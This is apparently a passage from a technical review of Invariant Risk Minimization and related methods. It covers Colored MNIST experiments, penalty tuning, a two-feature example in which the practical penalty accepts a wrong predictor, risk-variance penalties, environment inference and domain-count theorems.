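The shape satisfies the IRM constraint, since a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in every domain. The colour and the whole image both violate it. A red image has label 1 with probability about 0.8 in the first training domain and 0.9 in the second, while a green 7 has label 1 with probability 0.43 in the first, 0.25 in the second and 0.96 in the test domain. The exact two-level problem therefore favours the shape, and the experiment mainly tests whether a practical algorithm learns to use it.

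IRM made the relationship between the network's output and the label approximately the same in all three domains. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each output value, the curves for the three domains lay closer together under IRM than under ERM. They suspect that small samples explain why the curves still separated at extreme outputs, where there are few images. They also acknowledge that matching feature distributions within each label could in principle solve this task equally well, since digit shapes and label frequencies are the same in all three domains. A good score on Colored MNIST is therefore no evidence that IRM's kind of invariance is better than matching those distributions.

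### Five hundred steps and a weight of one million

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation*, describe the recipe that later methods inherited from the original IRMv1. Training takes only 500 gradient steps, each computed from all 50,000 training images. The first 190 steps are ordinary training, and the rest add the penalty with a weight of $\lambda = 10^6$.

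After step 190, the penalty weight of one million leaves the risk little influence, so training mostly drives the penalty down. If the gradient of a domain's risk with respect to the dummy multiplier is 0.001, the penalty is $10^6 \times 0.001^2 = 1$, more than the cross-entropy loss of random guessing (0.69). The ordinary phase probably matters because an untrained network's outputs are near zero, close to the null predictor, where a large penalty can trap training, as in the three-variable example.

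Zhang and colleagues found that batch size also affects the result. With batches of 1,024 images instead of the full set, IRMv1's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. The accuracy of a variant they call IRMv0, which penalises the gradient with respect to the whole decoder, rose from 65.4% to 68.4%. Accuracy across the seven methods they compared ranged from 65.4% to 67.9% with full batches and from 67.7% to 68.8% with small ones. Much of the earlier ranking may therefore have reflected batch size.

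These accuracies are averages over 19 test domains, with $p$ running from 0.05 to 0.95, and so are not directly comparable with the 2019 scores. Zhang and colleagues used many test domains because the ranking of methods depends on $p$. At 0.9 one rival method beat IRMv1, and below 0.4 the order was reversed. A little algebra explains this. Let $A$ be a trained predictor's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and $B$ its accuracy on the others. Its accuracy in a domain is then

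$$(1-p)A + pB,$$

a straight line in $p$. The average over the 19 domains is simply the accuracy at $p = 0.5$, and the slope measures reliance on colour. If the line rises with $p$, the predictor uses the colour backwards, and a single test at $p = 0.9$ rewards it for doing so. ERM averaged 49%, with a gap of 91 points between its best and worst domains. For IRMv1 with small batches the gap was 2 points.

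Other changes to the set-up did less damage. With training domains at $p = 0.1$ and $0.15$, which are harder to tell apart, IRMv1 reached 67.4%, and adding a third domain did not improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues made some classes, digits or colours more frequent than others in the training domains, IRMv1 fell to about 65% or 66%. They also found that widening the network beyond the usual 390 hidden units per layer lowered the accuracy of nearly every method.

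### Settings that the training domains would reject

The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to set aside some images from the training domains and keep the value whose model predicts them best. On Colored MNIST this procedure favours the wrong model by construction, because a model that follows colour is 85% accurate on those images and one that follows shape is at most 75% accurate. If zero is among the candidate values, the procedure will tend to choose it, which reduces the method to ERM.

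Setting aside a whole training domain does not help either. There are only two, so IRM would have to train on one, with no other domain to compare it with. Colour would also still predict 80% or 90% of the labels in the domain set aside.

A researcher who settles on a weight of one million must therefore have relied on either accuracy in the test domain or prior knowledge that colour misleads. Test accuracy is unavailable when the new domain is unseen, and a researcher who already knows that colour misleads could simply remove it and score 73%.

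Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization*, show how much IRM's result depends on which values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ are considered. They chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, but considered only four values between 10,000 and 100,000. With 60,000 images, IRM reached 67% accuracy in the test domain, as it had in 2019. So the exact value need not be tuned on test images, provided that someone has already ruled out small penalties. Ruling them out means deciding to prefer invariance over training accuracy, and the researchers did not derive that decision from the training data.

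The same experiments show that IRM needs a lot of data. With 1,000 images, IRM scored 23% in the test domain and ERM scored 22%. IRM rose to 40% with 10,000 images and to 50% with 30,000.

### Four ways to make colour misleading

In the original dataset, the colour is an effect of the label. To test whether IRM's advantage depends on this, Ahuja and colleagues built three variants in which colour misleads for other reasons.

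The first is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label given the full input does not. The researchers flip no labels and assign colours at random. They then discard images selectively, so that colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of the remaining images in the two training environments and in 10% of those in the test environment. Because shape fully determines the label, ERM can learn the right rule from enough data.

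In the second variant, the colour indicates whether the label was flipped. A network that reads both shape and colour can undo most of the flips in training, but the same rule is usually wrong in the test. The flip is a hidden confounder, since it affects both the label and the colour. The third variant is a hybrid in which the colour follows the label with probability 0.8 and the flip otherwise.

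| What the colour reflects | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which images were kept (covariate shift) | 92% | 90% |
| Whether the label was flipped (confounding) | 32% | 55% |
| The label (original version) | 28% | 67% |
| The label or the flip (hybrid) | 40% | 67% |

These results are for 60,000 images. Under covariate shift, IRM did better than ERM with 1,000 and 10,000 images but worse at the other three sizes. In the confounded version, IRM did much better than ERM but only a little better than chance. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that removing correlations of this kind may require more data.

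Their theory predicts most of this pattern. Suppose that training chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors and that the loss never exceeds $L$. Under covariate shift, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of samples exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

For a large set of candidates, the bound for IRM is the same except for a 4 in place of the 2. This adds $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log 2$, which does not grow with the number of candidates. Both methods approach the same predictor, and neither has a clear advantage.

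With confounders or effects of the target among the inputs, ERM stays biased however much data it has. IRM comes within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal weights once the number of samples exceeds

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

where $L'$ bounds the derivative of the loss with respect to the dummy multiplier. By this bound, halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data.

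The guarantee covers linear and polynomial models. It excludes candidates close to the null predictor, and the number of domains it needs grows as $n^k$ for $n$ inputs and polynomials of degree $k$. A neural network trained on two domains is well outside these conditions, so the theorem does not cover the image results, although they agree with it.

The theorem also does not determine how large ERM's bias is. In a confounded regression with ten inputs, IRM's squared error was 0.59 and ERM's was 1.48 with 50 samples, but both had an error of 0.07 with 2,000 samples because the bias in this set-up was small. In the covariate-shift regression with 2,000 samples, ERM's error was 0.018 and IRM's was 0.035. IRM can therefore be less accurate than ERM when there is no unstable correlation to remove.

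### Giving each domain its own decoder

IRMv1 replaces the inner minimisations with a penalty. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep them, but give each of the $m$ domains a decoder $w^e$ of its own. Every prediction uses the average of the decoders,

$$w^{\mathrm{av}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} w^e,$$

and each domain adjusts only its own $w^e$ to lower its own risk. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no domain can lower its risk by changing its decoder while the others keep theirs.

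If sums and multiples of allowed decoders are also allowed, these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. Suppose some decoder $w'$ does better than the average in domain $e$. Replacing that domain's decoder with $m w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q$ turns the average into $w'$, so the original state was not an equilibrium. Conversely, if the average is optimal in every domain, no switch can improve on it. The argument also works for nonlinear decoders, which IRMv1's scalar multiplier does not cover.

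Finding an equilibrium is harder. In the simpler version, Ahuja and colleagues feed the raw image to the decoders and update each domain's decoder in turn with gradient steps. They prove that dropping the encoder loses no invariant predictor, as long as the encoders considered are invertible. But an invertible encoder discards nothing, and on Colored MNIST the relation between the whole image and the label differs between domains. For a green 7, the best average output is a probability of 0.43 for one domain and 0.25 for the other. If the decoders can be any functions, this game has no equilibrium, and the two domains' updates can keep pushing the average in opposite directions indefinitely.

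Training did oscillate. The paper analyses a version of the dataset with pictures of clothing, where the model's accuracy swung between about 88%, when it relied strongly on colour, and about 75%, when it hardly did. On the turn of the domain with less reliable colours, the errors came from images with misleading colours, and the update reduced the model's reliance on colour. The other domain's update restored that reliance.

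Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low phase, once accuracy on the training data fell below a threshold they had chosen from the accuracy plot. On Colored MNIST the model then scored 59.9% in the test domain, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. A version that also trained an encoder scored 49.1%. IRMv1 averaged 62.8% in the same comparison, but its standard deviation over ten runs was 9.6 points, compared with 2.5 in the 2019 paper. Stopping in the low phase assumes that the feature that predicts better in training is the misleading one, and the same prior knowledge justifies a huge $\lambda$.

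Zhang and colleagues object that the game ends with an ensemble of different decoders, whereas IRM asks for a single one. Their own method alternates three steps:

1. Each domain's decoder takes one gradient step on that domain's risk.
2. The average of the decoders replaces all of them.
3. The encoder takes a step to lower the total risk plus a penalty, the squared gradient of each domain's risk with respect to the shared decoder.

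The second step takes little computation because the average of the separate decoders is exactly the common decoder closest to them, as *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) notes. But an average of several optimal decoders may not be optimal in any environment. When Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty in the third step, the gradients stayed large throughout training.

The full method averaged 69.5% accuracy over the 19 test domains, with a gap of 1.0 point between the best and worst domains. This was the best result in the comparison apart from the 73.4% scored by the network trained on grey images. IRMv0, which uses the same penalty without separate decoders, reached 68.4%, so the improvement is modest. The choice of penalty mattered more, as the new method's accuracy fell to 62.7% when the variance of the risks was used instead.

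### Changing the penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* attributes the weakness of IRMv1 to the penalty itself. If the total training risk is at most $\delta$ and the slope of each risk with respect to the dummy multiplier changes at a rate of at most $L$, then the squared gradient that IRMv1 penalises is at most $2L\delta$ in every training domain. This is because the risk cannot be negative, and a risk that was steep near zero would soon fall below it. Any encoder that fits the training data well enough therefore has a small penalty, even if it relies on colour.

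On Colored MNIST, predicting from colour alone produces too many errors for the bound to be very informative. But a large network can use colour for most examples and memorise those where colour gives the wrong label, which may partly explain why wider networks did worse.

The proposed remedy squares the gradient for each example before averaging:

$$J_e = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e), Y^e)|^2\,\big].$$

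This quantity is linear in the distribution of the data, so a weighted sum of the $J_e$ equals the value for a mixture of the domains. With negative weights, the sum extrapolates to domains more extreme than any in training. The method takes the worst case over weights that sum to one and are at least $\alpha_{\min}$:

$$(1 - m\,\alpha_{\min})\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e.$$

On Colored MNIST, a predictor that follows the shape and outputs the correct log-odds has a calculated $J_e$ of 0.23 in both training domains. For a predictor that follows the colour, with log-odds fitted to the pooled data, $J_e$ is 0.49 in one domain and 0.28 in the other. With $\alpha_{\min} = -1$, the penalty stays at 0.23 for the shape predictor and rises to 0.70 for the colour predictor.

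Unlike the original penalty, the new one is not zero for the right predictor, because each flipped label contributes to it. It is zero for the null predictor, so a very large $\lambda$ would favour a useless model. A second version of the method adds the variance of $J_e$ across domains to the sum. The paper reports that its penalties beat other IRM variants in accuracy and calibration on synthetic data and four image datasets.

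Another line of work draws on total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall. Engineers minimise it to remove noise from images. Under certain conditions, IRMv1's squared gradient is a type of total variation penalty on the risk as the decoder varies. An alternative penalty uses the absolute value of the gradient, because that form preserves sharp edges better in image restoration.

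*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) also avoids choosing $\lambda$ by hand. A second network takes the encoder's parameters as input and outputs $\lambda$. It learns to maximise the penalty, while the encoder learns to minimise the sum of risk and penalty. If $\lambda$ could grow without limit, only encoders with zero penalty would have a finite objective value, which would restore the original constraint. The theory assumes bounded parameters, which keeps $\lambda$ finite.

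The paper guarantees that the parameters converge, but not that they converge to a solution. It sets the length of step $k$ to $1/k^q$ with $q > 1$, so the total distance travelled is finite and the parameters must settle somewhere. On simulated data with known domains, the learned weight raised average test accuracy from 86.7% for IRM to 89.0% with the same squared penalty.

### When nobody has recorded the domains

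All these methods require each training example to be labelled with its domain. In 2021, Creager and colleagues proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which removes this requirement. EIIL trains an ordinary ERM model, freezes it, and searches for the division of the training data into groups that maximises this model's IRMv1 penalty. It then runs IRM with those groups as domains.

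Colored MNIST suits this procedure. The ERM model follows the colour, so the most damaging division puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. A red image then always has label 1 in the first group and never in the second, a much sharper contrast than the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 in the true domains. The shape still predicts 75% of the labels in both groups, because the colour flips were independent of the shape. Inferred groups can therefore work better for IRM than the true domains.

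But the procedure works only because the ERM model happens to rely on the unstable feature. Suppose the roles were reversed in a second dataset, so that the colour disagreed with the label 15% of the time in both domains, while the shape disagreed 20% of the time in one and 30% in the other. The colour would then be the invariant feature. If the two domains were the same size, the pooled data would have exactly the same distribution as the pooled Colored MNIST data. In both cases the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85%, independently of each other given the label. EIIL would therefore find the same groups and keep the shape, which would now be the wrong answer. No other method that sees only the pooled data could be right in both cases either.

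Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in general, no method can learn invariant features from data with unknown domains without further assumptions or information. Their method, ZIN, therefore requires auxiliary variables, such as the time or place at which each example was collected. As Wang and colleagues describe it, one network uses these variables to compute weights that assign each example to domains. This network is trained to maximise the invariance penalty, while the encoder and decoder are trained to reduce it. The collection date would resolve the ambiguity above if colour's link to the label changed over time but shape's did not.

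Wang and colleagues compared these methods on a different dataset, also called Colored MNIST. It has ten digit classes and red, green or blue backgrounds, so the 75% ceiling does not apply. EIIL scored 82.4%, ZIN 95.0%, and ZIN with a learned $\lambda$ 96.7%. The auxiliary variables were the average red, green and blue values of each image, which directly reveal the background colour, so ZIN received as input the feature it was supposed to discard.

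The results were less favourable on simulated data whose distribution shifts over time. IRM with the true domains averaged 86.7%, EIIL 81.6% and ZIN 79.2%, although a learned $\lambda$ raised ZIN to 89.2%.

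## Two binary features: where the practical penalty accepts the wrong encoder

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all predictions would reduce the risk in some domain. On Colored MNIST, this check was enough to suppress the model's use of colour. Kamath and colleagues reduced that dataset to two binary features, so that they could write down every predictor, and found that this success depended on how noisy the labels were.

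In their model, the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The feature $X_1$, which stands for shape, differs from $Y$ with the same probability $\alpha$ in every domain. The feature $X_2$, which stands for colour, differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$, which varies between domains. Given $Y$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. The loss is half the squared error, so the null predictor, which always outputs 0, has a risk of 0.5.

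Setting $\alpha = 0.25$ and training on domains with $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.2$ gives the probabilities of Colored MNIST. ERM follows $X_2$, and at $\beta = 0.9$ its risk is 0.985, about twice that of the null predictor. Full IRM, with an unrestricted decoder, returns $0.5X_1$, whose risk is 0.375 in every domain. The scalar version, which enforces the zero-gradient condition exactly but tests only the multiplier, returns the same predictor.

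### Cleaner labels, worse result

Now let $\alpha = 0.1$, with training domains at $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$. The stable feature is the better predictor in both domains, so the problem looks easier than before.

| Predictor | Output at $X_1=1, X_2=1$ | Output at $X_1=1, X_2=-1$ | Risk at $\beta=0.2$ | Risk at $\beta=0.25$ | Risk at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
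| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

For the other two inputs the outputs are the same with the sign reversed. (The paper prints 0.28 for ERM at $\beta = 0.9$, but the predictor it lists has a risk of 0.30 there and 0.28 at $\beta = 0.8$.)

The scalar version relies on the unstable feature more than ERM does, with a weight of 0.33 on $X_2$ compared with 0.25 for ERM. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar version, so a stronger penalty makes the predictor less robust.

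The failure affects only the predictors' confidence. All three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so they are all 90% accurate in every domain, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would not notice the failure.

### Two errors that cancel

The predictors in the table are odd, meaning that $f(-x) = -f(x)$, and with two binary features every odd predictor has the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. Write $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b = 1-2\beta$ for the correlations of the two features with the label. The zero-gradient condition $\mathbb{E}[f(f-Y)] = 0$ then becomes one quadratic equation per domain:

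$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2.$$

Subtracting the equation for one domain from that for another leaves $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the solutions are the null predictor and $aX_1$, the predictor we want. Otherwise $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, and substituting this back gives two more:

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

Kamath and colleagues found the solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, later supplied this derivation. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the weights are $0.625$ and $\pm 0.331$, and the positive sign gives the predictor in the table.

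The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, which means $\alpha$ is below 0.146 or above 0.854. Colored MNIST flips 25% of its labels, so this failure could not appear there. With logistic loss, the extra solutions exist for $\alpha$ below 0.077. Accuracy never suffers in this family because $|w_1| > |w_2|$ whenever $a^2 < 1$, so $X_1$ always determines the sign.

We can confirm by hand that the false solution is not invariant. Take the inputs with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the labels $+1$ and $-1$ have relative weights $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, so the mean label is $0.10/0.26 = 0.385$. At $\beta = 0.25$ the weights are 0.225 and 0.075, and the mean is 0.5. The false predictor outputs 0.294 for these inputs, but the optimal unrestricted decoder would output 0.385 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second, so no single decoder is optimal in both.

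The scalar test misses this because the predictor makes a second error in the opposite direction.

| Inputs with $X_1 = 1$ | False predictor | Mean of $Y$ at $\beta=0.2$ | Mean of $Y$ at $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2 = 1$ | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| $X_2 = -1$ | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.5 |

The predictor is slightly overconfident when the features agree and much too underconfident when they disagree. Scaling all predictions down would correct the first error and worsen the second. The two effects cancel exactly in both domains when weighted by how often each case occurs.

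More domains do not remove the false solutions, because their weights depend on $a$ but not on $b$. Their penalty is zero in every domain with the same $\alpha$, so only the training risk can rule them out. The false predictor's risk is $0.085 + 0.331\beta$, which is below 0.18 when $\beta$ is below about 0.288. Since this risk is linear in $\beta$, the total depends only on the average $\beta$ of the training domains. Adding any number of domains with $\beta$ under 0.28 therefore leaves the choice unchanged, and adding one very different domain may not be enough to change it. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses domains with $\beta$ at 0.11 and 0.4, which average 0.255, and the scalar version still selects the false predictor. If the average exceeds about 0.71, it selects the mirror image, with a negative weight on $X_2$.

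### The same probabilities with real digits

Kamath and colleagues rebuilt Colored MNIST with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$ to see whether trained networks fail in the same way. For each method, they trained 100 fully connected networks with squared loss and randomly drawn hyperparameters. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM with the original probabilities, but this advantage disappeared with the new ones. Under the new probabilities, the network with the best training objective for each method did about as well in the test domain as the null predictor.

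This confirms only part of the theory, which predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM. The gap was more visible in a network that processed the grey image and the colour in separate branches, and clearest when the researchers swapped the roles and made colour the stable feature. The gap was generally harder to see with logistic loss. A network may not reach the exact solution, good or bad, when it cannot read digits perfectly and its training algorithm may stop short of the optimum.

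### Two invariant features and one bad choice

An unrestricted decoder would remove the false solutions, but full IRM can still select the wrong predictor. The first section gave the risks of two predictors that are invariant in every domain of a family with parameter $\theta$. Training favours the wrong one because of how the two are constructed.

Both features take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The first takes each value a third of the time. The second is zero with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$ and otherwise equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$. In every domain the mean of $Y$ is $0.3X_1$ given the first feature and $0.3X_2$ given the second. The risk of predicting $0.3X_2$ is

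$$\tfrac12\big(1 - 0.09\,\mathbb{E}[X_2^2]\big) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[X_2^2]$ is the probability that $X_2$ is not zero. The meaning of the second feature never changes, but the share of examples in which it carries any information does. When $\theta$ is negative it is informative more often than $X_1$, and as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$ it is almost always zero.

IRM cannot use both features, because the mean of $Y$ given both depends on $\theta$. The researchers checked all 511 non-empty sets of the nine possible inputs by computer and found that an invariant predictor can use at most one of the features. If the average $\theta$ in the training domains is negative, IRM selects $X_2$.

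A stricter rule would require the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every domain. The risk would then be the same everywhere, and the rule would select $X_1$. But no encoder can satisfy this rule if the label frequencies differ between domains. In the earlier two-town example, the rule would exclude exposure to the toxin even though it causes the illness. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the domains that could occur.

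### Small errors in the probabilities

All these results assume the probabilities are known exactly. Kamath and colleagues imitated finite samples by taking three domains that IRM handles correctly and shifting each probability slightly.

| | Exact $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Shifted $(\alpha, \beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | (0.25, 0.1) | (0.245, 0.105) |
| Domain 2 | (0.25, 0.2) | (0.255, 0.195) |
| Domain 3 | (0.25, 0.3) | (0.251, 0.302) |

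Shifts of 0.005 are roughly the sampling error expected from 7,500 examples per domain. Yet the scalar version returns the null predictor on the shifted domains. The best coefficient on $X_1$ is 0.51 in the first domain, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third, so no multiple of $X_1$ except zero satisfies all three equations. Adding $X_2$ does not help, because three equations in two unknowns generally have no common solution apart from zero. With an unrestricted decoder, even the null predictor can fail, because label frequencies in finite samples also differ slightly between domains.

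IRMv1 tolerates small violations if $\lambda$ is moderate. On the shifted domains, its solution stayed close to the exact one as $\lambda$ increased, then jumped to the null predictor, because a large $\lambda$ magnifies even a tiny penalty. The predictor $0.5X_1$ has a total penalty of about 0.00005 on these domains. At $\lambda = 10^6$, the weight in the Colored MNIST recipe, this adds 51 to the objective, whereas the null predictor's total risk is 1.5. A weight that large can give a useful model only if training stops before reaching the minimum, or if the samples are large enough to make the violations much smaller.

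The penalty weight should therefore grow with the amount of data, but not too fast. Kamath and colleagues also suggest allowing any decoder whose risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in each domain. They leave open how to train this version in practice.

### A more flexible decoder

Testing more than a multiplier can rule out the false solutions. Here it would be enough to let the decoder also add a multiple of the cubed prediction, which would require $\mathbb{E}[f^3(f-Y)] = 0$ as well as $\mathbb{E}[f(f-Y)] = 0$. The errors at 0.956 and 0.294 have different weights in the two equations, so they cannot cancel in both. Each error would have to be zero in each domain, which is impossible because the means differ between domains.

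This does not generalise to predictors with many output values. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, show that with any finite set of decoder functions, each condition compares an average involving the label with another average that varies between domains. Errors at many output values can again offset one another. Richer decoders shrink the set of false solutions but are not guaranteed to eliminate it.

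Calibration is a direct way to state the full condition. A predictor is calibrated if the examples that receive a given output have the mean label that output implies. The false predictor is badly calibrated in both domains, since it outputs 0.294 where the mean is 0.385 or 0.5. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) treats calibration in every domain as a form of invariance and adapts an existing calibration method to several domains. One practical advantage is that researchers already have standard scores for measuring calibration.

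### Penalising differences in risk

V-REx, the method from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, drops the decoder test and penalises the variance of the training risks:

$$\min_f \sum_e R^e(f) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

It rejects the false solution because the risks there are 0.151 and 0.167, whereas those of $0.8X_1$ are both 0.18. It also selects no other false solution among odd predictors. The part of the risk that depends on $b$ is $b\,w_2(a\,w_1 - 1)$, so the risks are equal only if $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/a$. When $\alpha = 0.1$, predictors with $w_1 = 1/a$ have a risk of at least 0.28, so the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risks is $0.8X_1$.

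The scalar condition allows a non-zero $w_2$ only if $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, which contradicts $w_1 = 1/a$. Together, the two conditions therefore leave only the null predictor and the correct one. Chen and colleagues prove that this combination recovers IRM's invariant predictors for every $\alpha$ in the two-bit family.

V-REx alone would suffice here, but they keep the IRMv1 penalty because the variance of the risks becomes tiny when the domains are similar. For $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$, the false predictor's risks have a variance of 0.00007, and the weight $\gamma$ must exceed about 600 before $0.8X_1$ has a lower objective value. For $\beta = 0.11$ and $0.4$, a weight of about 10 is enough. On Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues found that V-REx lost accuracy faster than IRMv1 as they brought the two training domains closer together. In text classification, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*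 (2026) reports that even a small difference between domains helped IRM, and that its accuracy on new domains also tended to rise as the difference grew.

Even with the right objective, training may not find its minimum. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of sampling the data in a regression where the target was $\sin(X_1) + 1$ and a second input was misleading. The combined penalty with fixed weights failed badly for one of them, while an optimiser that adjusted the weights during training recovered the right function almost perfectly for both.

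*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal risk across domains can identify causes in linear models if the domains include three interventions on each input, each holding it at a different value. For a wrong predictor, equal risk requires the held value to solve a quadratic equation. Such an equation has at most two solutions, so the risk can't be equal at all three values. The proof assumes that the inputs include all the causes and that the target is equally noisy in every domain.

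Without that last assumption, it is a mistake to require equal risk. In the three-variable regression, where the target's own noise differed between domains, this requirement selected the effect and rejected the cause. The same problem can arise in classification when some inputs have noisier labels than others. Suppose the shape agrees with the label for 95% of sharp images and 65% of blurred ones, and that half of the images are blurred in one domain and 90% in the other. The correct predictor has the same meaning in both domains, and IRM accepts it, but its risks are 0.275 and 0.419. V-REx can narrow this gap by making worse predictions on the sharp images. In the example with $\theta$, however, the changing risk of $X_2$ is a useful warning, because a feature with constant risk is available. We cannot tell from the data alone whether a domain is harder for every good predictor or only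 for the one under test.

V-REx has done better than IRM in some experiments where the mix of inputs also changes. The same paper made some classes, digits or shades of colour rarer in one domain of Colored MNIST than in the other, and V-REx beat IRM in all three variants. But under strong imbalance, a random search over hyperparameters found better-than-chance V-REx models in only 2% to 24% of trials, and found no better-than-chance IRM models. *RMBRec* (2026) compared V-REx with two gradient penalties for a recommender system and adopted V-REx because it performed best.

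### Fixing the average prediction for each label

Huh and Baidya attribute the failure to the way IRM compares domains. Under squared loss, the scalar condition requires $\mathbb{E}[fY] = \mathbb{E}[f^2]$ within each domain, but does not require these values to match across domains. The false predictor satisfies the condition even though both sides are 0.698 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.665 at $\beta = 0.25$.

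Their alternative holds fixed the mean prediction given the label, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Y]$, across domains, instead of the mean label given the prediction. This is weaker than requiring the features to have the same distribution within each label across domains. The practical version requires only that $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ be equal in all domains. In the two-bit model this quantity is $a\,w_1 + b\,w_2$, so any two domains with different $\beta$ force $w_2 = 0$. The remaining predictors form a straight line, along which the risk has a single minimum at $w_1 = a$. The null predictor is also on this line, but gradient descent does not get stuck there because it can move along the line without violating the constraint.

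On a version of Colored MNIST with less label noise than the original, IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty ended near the null predictor and had a test accuracy of 52%. Huh and Baidya then trained both IRMv1 and the new method with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a term that accumulates the remaining constraint violation, so it doesn't need a huge penalty weight. IRMv1 then reached 91% accuracy with a test risk of 0.47, while the new method reached 90% with a test risk of 0.29. As in the two-bit model, the predictors had similar accuracy but relied on colour to different degrees.

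The new principle requires the label frequencies and the distribution of the stable features to be the same in every domain, whereas IRM requires only a stable mean of the label given those features. The principle therefore rejects exposure in the two-towns example, as does matching features within each label. It also fails on the three-variable regression that IRM solves. For the predictor $f = aX_1 + bX_2$, the expectation $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ equals $s(a + 2b)$, which is the same at $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if $a = -2b$. The predictor with the lowest risk under that constraint is the null predictor.

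## A linear mixture of Gaussian features: how many domains are needed

In the two-bit model, two domains were enough for the exact IRM problem to exclude the unstable feature. With several unstable features, an encoder can combine them so that a change in one offsets a change in another, and it takes more domains to rule out the combination. Selecting good inputs does not help if every input mixes stable and unstable information, as pixels do.

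### Invariance that transfers to every domain

Arjovsky and colleagues model such inputs as a linear scrambling of hidden variables:

$$Y = \gamma \cdot Z_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2).$$

The target depends on the hidden vector $Z_1$ in the same way in every domain, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The second hidden vector, $Z_2$, may be correlated with $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$ in ways that change between domains. The learner is given only the $d$-dimensional vector $X$, which a fixed matrix $S$ produces by mixing $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. We assume that some linear map recovers $Z_1$ from $X$, so there is an ideal linear predictor $v^*$ that outputs $\gamma \cdot Z_1$. The three-variable regression is the special case in which $S$ does not mix the two vectors.

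The theorem concerns linear encoders of rank $r$, meaning that the output can vary in $r$ independent directions. If such an encoder has a shared optimal linear decoder in more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different training domains, the same decoder is optimal in every possible domain.

The proof counts dimensions. Let $v$ be the combined predictor. If the decoder is optimal in domain $e$, the encoder must map the vector

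$$q_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$$

to zero, because $q_e$ is half the gradient of the risk. An encoder of rank $r$ maps only a $(d-r)$-dimensional space to zero, so the vectors from all the domains must fit inside that space. "Sufficiently different" means that for any $v$ other than $v^*$ they span more than $d-r$ dimensions. The predictor must therefore be $v^*$.

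The formula for the number of domains comes from working out when this assumption is reasonable. For $m$ vectors to fit into $d-r$ dimensions, each vector after the first $d-r$ must satisfy $r$ equations, and only the $d$ coordinates of $v$ can be adjusted to satisfy them. Once the total number of equations, $r(m-d+r)$, exceeds $d$, they cannot all hold for almost every choice of the matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]$.

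With ten inputs, the guarantee requires more than 19 domains for an encoder of rank one and more than seven for an encoder of rank five. But the IRM objective does not fix the rank. IRMv1's encoder outputs a single number, and the resulting predictor may also have a decomposition of higher rank. The guarantee covers every rank only with at least $2d$ domains.

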